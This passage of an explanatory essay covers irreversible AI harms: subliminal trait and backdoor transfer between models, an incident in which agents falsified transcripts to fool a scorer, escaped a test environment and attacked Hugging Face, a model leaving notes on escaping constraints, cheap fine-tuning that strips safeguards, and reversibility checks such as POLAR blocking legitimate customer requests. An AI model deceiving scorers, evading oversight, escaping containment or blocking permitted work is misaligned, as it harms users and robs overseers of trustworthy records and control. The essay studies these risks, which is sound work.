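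More copies don't help if they share the compromise. Let *q* be the chance that a reference has the same fault as the suspected tool, given that the tool has it. A backup made after the compromise has a *q* of 1, and so do ten such backups. If two references each have a *q* of 10% and are independent, the chance that both have the fault is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If both come from the same source, the chance could be as high as 10%, and the second reference adds nothing.

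Independence is hard to achieve in practice. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler argued that this doesn't undermine his method, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same intricate, self-copying attack by accident. His argument is less convincing for AI models, which can pick up the same fault from shared training data without any attack.

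The reference also has to last until somebody needs it:

time to detect the compromise < time the clean reference survives

Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a corrupted grader or dataset went unnoticed for that long, a developer that routinely deleted checkpoints and logs after 60 days would have no clean copy left, and nobody would have had reason to question the deletion that made the damage irreversible.

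### Models that help to build other models

AI models are doing more of the work of building their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the proportion of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. These figures indicate how much of this work could pass a model's faults on to its successors, but they are not evidence that any of it does.

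The closest experimental parallel to Thompson's compiler is *subliminal learning*, first described by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) in *Subliminal Learning*. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The same process could pass on misaligned behaviour. A person checking the training data would see only numbers, much as a programmer reading Thompson's source would see only an ordinary compiler.

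The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in 2026. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple, the mechanism was unclear, and the teacher and student in the examples were based on the same model.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the finding to skills. Researchers trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers counted letters more accurately than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher. The paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input and the nearest equivalent to Thompson's login password.

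The student improved partially, whereas the compiler copied its fault exactly. This difference is important because a trait that weakens with each generation would tend to die out unless something renewed it. If half of its strength survived each generation, only an eighth would remain after three.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Developers ordinarily train all the weights of a new frontier model, so this result is reassuring about accidental transfer, if it holds for much larger models and longer training. The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the strongest case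 using the Qwen model's default prompt, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about its preferences when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

Following Wheeler's method, a different model could serve as the independent check, but the evidence is mixed on whether it would avoid picking up the first model's traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The largest increase, for dogs, was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and most of the other preferences fell. In *Beyond Owls*, a student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% at counting letters, against 9.3% for its control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a trait can pass between a teacher and student that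 don't share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. It also found that transfer can work in one direction and not the other.

These results can all be true, because transfer may occur between some pairs of models and not others. So a developer can't assume a model is a clean reference just because another company made it. The developer would have to test the particular pair, in the direction it plans to use them.

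Even with a clean second model, people could not run a test as strong as Wheeler's. A model has no source code that specifies how it should behave, and two training runs don't normally produce identical weights. People can compare how two models answer many questions, but they might never ask the one that triggers a backdoor. Older models, hand-checked answers and data written before the suspected model existed are useful references, but they can't verify a successor as conclusively as a matching executable verifies a compiler.

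In these experiments, the researchers gave the teachers their traits, and the traits passed on as a side effect of training, so the results are not evidence that a model wants to influence its successor. A Reuters report, which Transformer cites, comes closer to showing a deliberate attempt. An internal OpenAI model "left notes apparently for future versions of itself" on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. The intended reader is an inference, as "apparently" indicates, and Transformer does not say that any later model followed the notes. Staff can delete a note once they find it, which is much easier than removing a trait from a model's weights.

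### Falsified records in the July incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. At least 96 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained entries that falsely described what an agent had done. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They found no sign that agents had succeeded in removing earlier entries, but they could not rule out subtler changes designed to be harder to find.

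Hundreds of agents worked together to deceive OpenAI's automated scorer. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers.

Whenever the investigators found agents reasoning about changing their transcripts, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The falsified records are therefore weak evidence of a plan to escape human oversight, and better evidence that agents will damage a record when they think it would keep them from passing. However, a transcript altered to fool a scorer will also mislead an investigator who relies on it.

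Wijk and colleagues compared the transcripts with a copy of the message board that the agents had used. A missing transcript would have left messages with no known sender. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, OpenAI supplied both records, so the comparison protects better against tampering by agents than against an omission by the company. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

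The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they analyzed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They checked what they could by hand. They saw no specific case of the model lying but said they could not rule out that it had lied. Hugging Face's own investigation had used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer.

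Regulators have little evidence of their own to compare with a developer's account. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But according to Transformer, companies can file these reports privately, the law sets no minimum standard for their content, and a single adviser reviews them. If a developer's logs are wrong, reports based on them will be too.

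### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The investigators learned the agents' goals mainly from their chains of thought. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter this reasoning, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen it. The reasoning therefore remained useful after other parts of the record had become suspect. It was still hard to interpret, and short excerpts often made little sense without a lot of context.

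OpenAI has said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This weakens detection even if every log is complete and every monitor is running, because the reasoning provides less usable information. It also makes it harder to determine later whether an agent made a mistake or pursued something it knew to be forbidden. A backup can't fix this, because there is no clearer version of the reasoning to restore. The developer would have to train the model differently, or give sensitive work to a model whose reasoning people can follow.

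The statement is not evidence that Astra hides anything, because training can make a model's reasoning terse or unfamiliar without giving the model an aim to conceal. But if a model did have that aim, its written reasoning is one place where people would hope to find it.

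## Releases that nobody can recall

Logs, monitors and shutdown mechanisms help people control an AI system, but if the system has already released something that can spread without it, they don't stop the spread. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, a pathogen passes from host to host, and people pass published weights to one another.

A computer worm or a disease spreads in much the same way whether a person, an AI system or an accident released it. Researchers can therefore learn about hazards released by AI systems from decades of experience with worms and diseases, even though people have almost no experience with AI releases themselves.

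### The containment condition

Epidemiologists describe spread using the *basic reproduction number*, R0. This is the average number of new cases that each case causes when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Vaccines, quarantines and software patches block a share of this transmission. The average number of new cases that each case still causes is the effective reproduction number, R:

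R = R0 × (1 − share of transmission blocked)

An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while R is below 1, so people have to block more than a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of transmission to stop it.

Suppose R0 is 4 and there are 100 cases. The threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The table shows how many new cases appear in the fifth and tenth rounds of transmission.

| Share blocked | R | New cases, round 5 | New cases, round 10 |
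|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 249 | 619 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 33 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking 70% of transmission takes a lot of work and slows the outbreak enormously, but it doesn't end it. Another ten percentage points does.

The same condition applies to replicating agents. Their R is the number of new copies each agent installs per day divided by the share of copies that stop each day. In the earlier example, R was 2 at the lower removal rate and about 0.67 at the higher one.

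To remove a hazard, people have to keep R below 1 until the last case is gone, even in places that nobody is monitoring. If they can't, they have to live with it and use patches, vaccines or other defences to make cases rarer or less harmful. These defences can work very well, but the effort never ends because every new computer or newborn child needs protection.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that attacks Windows computers, appeared in late November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published an emergency patch for the flaw it exploited. By January 2009 it may have infected almost nine million computers, according to estimates reported by SecurityWeek. To find more computers to infect, the worm scanned the local network, addresses near machines it had already infected, and random addresses, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. It could also spread on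 USB sticks.

Each machine infected with the Conficker worm generated about 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The criminals behind the worm needed to control only one of those names to send instructions, so defenders had to block them all. The Conficker Working Group, an industry coalition led by Microsoft, worked out the names in advance. It gave internet providers a blocklist of 50,000 names that some versions of the worm used, according to iTnews' *Killing Conficker, 1000 days on*. Defenders also *sinkholed* the network by taking over domain names so that infected machines contacted the defenders' servers.

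This cut the criminals off from the machines and prevented most of the harm they could have done with them. But the criminals also seem to have abandoned the worm later in 2009, so it is hard to say how much the blocking helped.

Nobody managed to remove the worm itself. About 6.5 million machines were infected when the working group disabled the command network, and 1.7 million still were at the end of 2011, according to Dark Reading (2012). By then Conficker was spreading mainly through weak or stolen passwords, which Microsoft's patch could not fix. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* found nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkholing. The security company Trend Micro still counted Conficker among the world's most prevalent malware nine years after it appeared, though its figures are for detections rather than infected machines. The working group considered its biggest failure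 to be that it did not clean up the infected computers.

These counts come from different methods, so they don't form a single curve, but the number of infections clearly fell, which means R was below 1. An R below 1 doesn't determine how soon the last infection will end, because a machine can stay infected for years if its owner doesn't notice. If a million infections halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to get down to one.

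Conficker was also unusually easy to tolerate, because it needed outside instructions to do most of its potential damage. A worm that erases disks on arrival doesn't need such instructions, and a replicating agent that carried its own model wouldn't either.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Epidemiologists commonly put the R0 of smallpox, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, at about 3.5 to 6. At an R0 of 5, the campaign had to block more than 80% of transmission.

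The smallpox campaign did not have to vaccinate 80% of the world's population, because health workers increasingly searched for cases, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them. This blocked transmission where it was happening. The approach suited smallpox because the rash made cases easy to find, people rarely spread the virus without symptoms, and a single vaccination protected someone for years. The virus also had no animal host in which it could survive the campaign and later reinfect people.

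Even this success was not quite complete. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. The campaign reversed the spread of the disease, but hundreds of millions of people had already died of it.

### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would have few of the features that made it possible to eradicate smallpox. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory.

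In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science in 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that the spread of mirror bacteria could be irreversible. Some of the 38 scientists had long aimed to create such bacteria, and most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria, whose molecules have the opposite handedness. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

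Nobody knows what R0 such an organism would have. The warning depends more on the share of transmission that people could block. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect some people and some fields, but that nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. The bacteria would also evolve as they spread. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly says that new treatments and vaccines for humans should be possible, though extremely difficult to develop and distribute, but that protecting every affected species and the environment probably would not be. If so, people could not remove the hazard and would struggle to live with it.

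Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a substance that doesn't occur in nature, so that it would die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and somebody else could deliberately remove it. High-security laboratories also have accidents. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures would bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

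Other scientists doubt parts of this argument. The *Chemistry World* opinion column *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling in which natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. If so, R0 outside the body could be low. But inside an animal whose immune system failed to clear them, mirror bacteria would have warmth and plenty of food, and *Microbial Primer* argues that even a bacterium without toxins would then be extremely dangerous. Zhu (2025), who works on mirror molecules, questions whether the immune response would be so weak. He points out that a whole mirror bacterium would contain complex sugars, whose handedness is less uniform in known life, and that these might provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins or DNA alone.

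The most important disagreement for policy is about timing. Adamala and colleagues think mirror life is at least a decade away and want to prohibit research that aims to create it, but not most work on mirror molecules. UK government science advisers write that creating it would be extremely difficult, "if even possible". Zhu agrees that it is far beyond present science and therefore thinks restrictions on basic research would be premature. Mirror molecules already have promising medical uses, for example in drugs that stay in the body for longer. He prefers *adaptive governance*, in which regulators update the rules as they learn more. He suggests using the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from its components as a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act.

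The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) rejects this approach. It argues that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also wants international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

Zhu's checkpoint is at least a specific event that people could notice. But it helps only if the next step takes much longer and governments can agree on rules in the meantime, and Kalra and colleagues list laws and treaties among the measures that need a long lead time. The two sides disagree less about the organism itself. Zhu says it should be uncontroversial to prohibit creating anything that could endanger human health or the environment. Such a ban would also give up little, since WHO sees few foreseeable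 benefits from mirror life that scientists couldn't get in other ways. Restricting the research that leads up to it could mean losing more benefits, and Zhu's objections are strongest there.

### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

A model's published weights are even harder to recall than a released pathogen, though they do nothing until somebody runs them. Suppose each person who has a file could pass it to 1,000 others. Authorities would have to block more than 99.9% of that sharing to keep R, the average number of people each holder passes the file to, below 1. Copies also don't disappear on their own, as most infections do, so one left on a disk could restart the spread years later.

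A developer can take down its download page and ask hosting companies to remove their copies, but this mostly affects people who haven't downloaded the model yet. After a public release, investigators would be looking for thousands of people who obtained their copies legally and mostly don't intend to misuse them, whereas they may be looking for a single thief if someone covertly copied the weights.

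Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, but he thinks governments could reverse a failure in AI chip monitoring. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. On this definition, a developer has to judge its model by the most dangerous version anybody could make from it, which may be very different from the version it publishes.

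Few safeguards still work after a model's weights are published. A company that only sells access to its model can screen requests, block answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. People who run the weights on their own machines can leave out the screening. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which further training can remove. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, according to earlier studies cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

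When someone finds a way around a commercial model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. People who intend to misuse the model want to keep the unpatched version, unlike most Windows users, who had a reason to want the patch against Conficker.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

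Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. *Deep Ignorance* tested one of the more promising methods, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker can't recover this knowledge by training away the model's refusals, because the model never learned it. The researchers filtered out material related to biological threats and then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning.

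The filtered models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), larger than the attacks in any of the related studies the researchers compared. The filtered models were the most resistant in all cases but one, and ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. Attacks on the models' internal representations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice tests, but not on fill-in-the-blank tests.

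In text, 300 million tokens is about 2,000 books. In computing power, it is very little. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so for a model with 7 billion parameters:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern data-centre GPU can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so this would take one GPU roughly nine hours. At the rental prices in Palisade's copying experiment, it would cost less than $20. The attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough suitable text. Filtering also can't stop people who already have the missing documents from giving them to the model. It probably protects better against novices than against experts.

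This method is hard to compare with others because studies have used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to solve this by running the same nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, including some versions with added defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can work against defences meant to resist fine-tuning.

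A defence that makes misuse harder is still worth having, since many people who might misuse a model have little skill or patience. But it has to work for as long as the model remains useful to them, including against methods that nobody has invented yet, and researchers can only test it against the methods they know.

### The case for publishing weights

Defenders need capable models too, sometimes without a provider's restrictions. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for this reason after the July break-in, and running it on its own computers let the company avoid sending the evidence to anyone else. But GLM-5.2 could also spread between household devices in Anthropic's tests, so the same model was useful for both investigating an attack and carrying one out.

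Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model, alter it and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer. Much of what they know about removable safeguards comes from such work, which also includes the experiments on hidden traits in Qwen and OLMo models. Without published weights, outsiders would depend much more on the companies' own accounts.

Supporters also worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies can run the best models, those companies and their governments can decide who may use the models and on what terms, and can cut off a customer or a whole country. Nobody can cut off people who already hold the weights. For these users, much of a release's value is that nobody can recall it.

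These arguments have influenced US policy considerably. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models without restricting the models at that time. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged their release. Barnett would prohibit the release of catastrophically dangerous models, but he doesn't think existing models are that dangerous and would let people keep running them. So people can support today's open models and still oppose releasing much more capable ones.

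Supporters of these releases often ask about *marginal risk*, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with search engines and other models. The question is sensible, because a model that adds nothing new is no more dangerous for being impossible to recall. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so a long series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each step looked small.

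A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't recall one it has already published, which is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. But waiting also leaves defenders without the model, and any concentration of power in the meantime may also be difficult to undo. A developer could instead share the weights with a limited group first, while there is still some chance of stopping further copies.

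Waiting is most useful if people spend the time preparing. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. So once a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, defenders have perhaps several months to fix such flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That may be long enough to write a patch, but it is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine. People also have to install the patch. Microsoft published one a month before the Conficker worm appeared, and the worm still infected millions of computers.

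## Predicting whether an action can be undone

People know before they publish a model's weights that they won't be able to recall them. Many other actions are harder to judge beforehand. Deleting a file, for example, can be undone only if there is a good backup. To predict whether an action can be undone, someone has to work out what situation it leads to and what people could still do from there.

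### States, actions and traps

Researchers usually describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, each a complete description of a situation, and a set of *actions* available in each state. *Transitions* specify which state an action leads to, sometimes with probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

An action is irreversible if no later sequence of available actions leads back to the earlier state or to an equally good one. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a strict definition from automated planning research, under which an action is reversible only if the initial state itself can be restored. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a looser definition, under which a mistake is recoverable if the same rewards are still obtainable afterwards. The looser definition is closer to what people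 usually care about, since a company that loses a server can buy another.

*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a *trap* as a state with very low reward and no way out. More generally, a trap is any state from which no acceptable state can be reached, even if many actions are still available there.

Suppose a company considers its situation acceptable as long as it has at least one complete copy of its records. The table lists six possible states.

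| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | Live data and a backup | A by changing nothing; B by deleting the backup; C by deleting the live data |
| B | Live data, no backup | B by changing nothing; A by making a backup; E by deleting the live data |
| C | Backup only, with time to restore it | A by restoring it; D by waiting |
| D | Backup only, which expires tonight; restoring it would take until tomorrow | E |
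| E | No copy | E by changing nothing; F by piecing some records together from old emails |
| F | Some of the records | F by changing nothing; E by losing them again |

States A to D are acceptable. States E and F are traps, because the company can move between them but can never get a complete copy back.

The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which a system can stay within acceptable states indefinitely. To find it, we start with all the acceptable states and repeatedly remove any state whose every move leads outside the remaining set, until there are none left to remove. Here we remove D because it leads only to E. A, B and C each have a move that stays within the remaining set, so they form the kernel.

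The point of no return is therefore the move from C to D. The company still has all its data at that moment, and nothing visibly goes wrong until the backup expires. The company could have reversed the deletion of the live data, but it waited too long to restore it.

The kernel depends on what people can do. If the hosting company could restore a backup within the hour, D would lead back to A and belong to the kernel. That is why Railway could rescue PocketOS when its founder could not.

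In practice, an action's outcome is often uncertain, and small risks add up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 99.9% chance of avoiding a trap, the chance of avoiding one throughout is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

### Why trial and error loses its guarantee

A reinforcement learning agent that knows nothing about its environment has to try actions to find out what they do. Proofs that such an agent will eventually do well usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that such an environment poses no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical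 assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover by itself.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the agent chooses at random, it earns on average about 500 points less over 1,000 steps than an agent that knew the right action. Over a million steps, the gap is about 500,000. More time doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was right only after it can no longer use the information. Refusing to choose would also mean giving up the chance of high reward.

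Some theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with what is still possible from its current state. Once it falls into a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the agent counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in this sense has to explore every trap, because one of them might contain a high reward.

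According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid traps in every possible environment. Most known approaches with guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Accepting fatal mistakes is reasonable in a simulator that people can reset, but only if the agent stays inside it, and in July OpenAI's agents left their test environment.

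### What asking a mentor restores

An agent can sometimes avoid this dilemma by asking a mentor who already knows the dangers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, without further assumptions, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the agent can learn it safely and ask less and less often.

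The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments with traps. The agent keeps a record of unfamiliar situations and what the mentor did in each. In a new situation, it chooses a tentative action and looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations are similar enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds the case to its record. It also asks at random times to improve its tentative choices.

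Plaut and colleagues proved bounds on how much reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and on how many questions it asks. Over a run of T steps, both grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero as runs get longer. The agent eventually does about as well as the mentor with very little help. Its total extra risk of catastrophe also approaches zero, because the algorithm requires a closer match in longer runs before the agent acts alone.

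In n dimensions, halving the bound on the share of steps with a question requires a run 2^(2n + 2) times as long. The run must be 16 times as long for one dimension, 64 times for two and about four million times for ten. These are worst-case figures, and an agent might do much better in practice.

The proof assumes that an action that is right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, measures similarity perfectly, and knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Measuring similarity perfectly means recognising every unfamiliar situation, which no existing system can do. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

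The guarantee also compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor would walk into a trap, the agent may follow.

### Safe exploration

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a way for an agent to explore without a mentor. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability δ:

probability of returning after a recall ≥ δ

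For the helicopter, returning means landing intact. If δ is 99%, the agent may try a manoeuvre only as part of a policy that keeps the chance of landing intact at 99% or more.

Even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that passes is safe under the agent's beliefs about the environment, but the check also rejects some safe policies. In their experiments, which included simulated Martian terrain, the agent explored better than standard methods did. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later obtained similar guarantees with less computation.

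A rule that the agent must always be able to return to an earlier state would also forbid some ordinary tasks, such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this example to argue for a penalty instead of a prohibition. The agent receives its reward for the task minus a penalty for changing its environment. A well-chosen penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent saves by walking into a vase instead of around it, but not the value of making the omelette.

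### Relative reachability

The penalty for an irreversible action has to depend on how much the action takes away. A simple version checks only whether the agent can return to a *baseline* state, such as the one that would exist if it had done nothing. But this gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one of 100 vases gets no further penalty for breaking the rest.

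Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states become harder to reach. Let s be the current state and b the baseline state. Write R(s; x) for how easily the agent can reach state x from s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative reachability is:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. Because of the maximum, the agent is penalized for losing options but not rewarded for gaining them.

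In the example of the company's records, let R be 1 if a state is reachable at all and 0 if it isn't. All six states are reachable from A, B and C. From E, only E and F are. If the agent deletes the live data when there is no backup, the company moves from B to E and loses access to four of the six states:

d = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

If it deletes the live data when there is a backup, the company moves from A to C and d is 0. The penalty for the same command therefore depends on the state.

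The choice of baseline can create strange incentives. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant has a reason to take sushi away from a hungry customer, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

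Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. To include delayed effects, they also compare what would happen after each choice if the agent did nothing from then on. This penalizes deleting the live data in state A, because the backup would eventually expire. In small grid worlds, this combination avoided the unwanted behaviour they tested for.

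However, the formula does not penalize the agent for waiting in state C until it is too late, because it compares each action with doing nothing. An agent responsible for restoring backups would need a separate reward for doing so. The formula also counts every state equally, so its results depend on how someone divides the world into states. A list with thousands of furniture arrangements and only one state for a lost customer database would give the furniture far too much weight.

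### Learning which changes are one-way

Nobody can list every state of most real environments. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) tried to learn reversibility from experience instead. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, they trained a model to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If an agent often sees an intact vase followed by a broken one but never the reverse, the change is probably irreversible. Nobody has to label the examples, because the order of events serves as the label.

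*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that this method examines only a fixed period of time, so it can miss a route back that takes longer. The method also uses one threshold for every situation, which someone has to adjust for each new environment. The paper replaces the trained classifier with a running estimate of reversibility and adds an explicit rollback operation. In a simulator, rollback can be a simple reset. Outside one, somebody has to build a rollback operation for each system the agent can change, and some changes can't be rolled back.

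*When to Ask for Help* instead uses a learned estimate to decide when an agent needs a person to intervene. Its method, PAINT, checks whether the agent has probably entered an irreversible state. This works for a stuck robot that somebody can pick up, but it is less useful when the person can't repair the damage either.

All these methods learn from changes that have already happened, so they provide little basis for predicting an irreversible event that has never occurred.

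### Reversibility checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent can use thousands of tools in environments that nobody has fully described, so recent work focuses on the tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context (what it has read and written so far) from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting text, but it can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world.

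*Can You Undo It?* assigns five classes to 536 tools that agents can use through a common connection standard.

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable substitute at a known cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
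| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

About 57% of the tools that change anything are labeled irreversible, but these labels are drafts and far from settled. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with only 75, and rated 67 of the tools as harder to reverse than their draft labels indicated.

The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another, so a single label for an action like closing a browser tab will be wrong for some users. In one experiment, researchers closed a tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered a draft from an editor with formatting.

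Before an agent uses a tool, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the result, given the current situation. It relies on a hand-written list of which actions reverse or compensate for which others. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. A sequence with ten perfect steps and one impossible one therefore scores 0, whereas averaging would give a misleading 0.91. POLAR blocks the action if the sequence scores below 0.8.

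Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. They mostly fell in the shop tests, where POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

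It is not clear that searching for an undo sequence helped. In a separate set of airline runs, the full method raised the score by 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every change raised it by 0.087. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so blocking nearly every change wasn't reliably better. The scores measure completed tasks, and Kang and colleagues had no independent record of which blocked actions would have caused harm.

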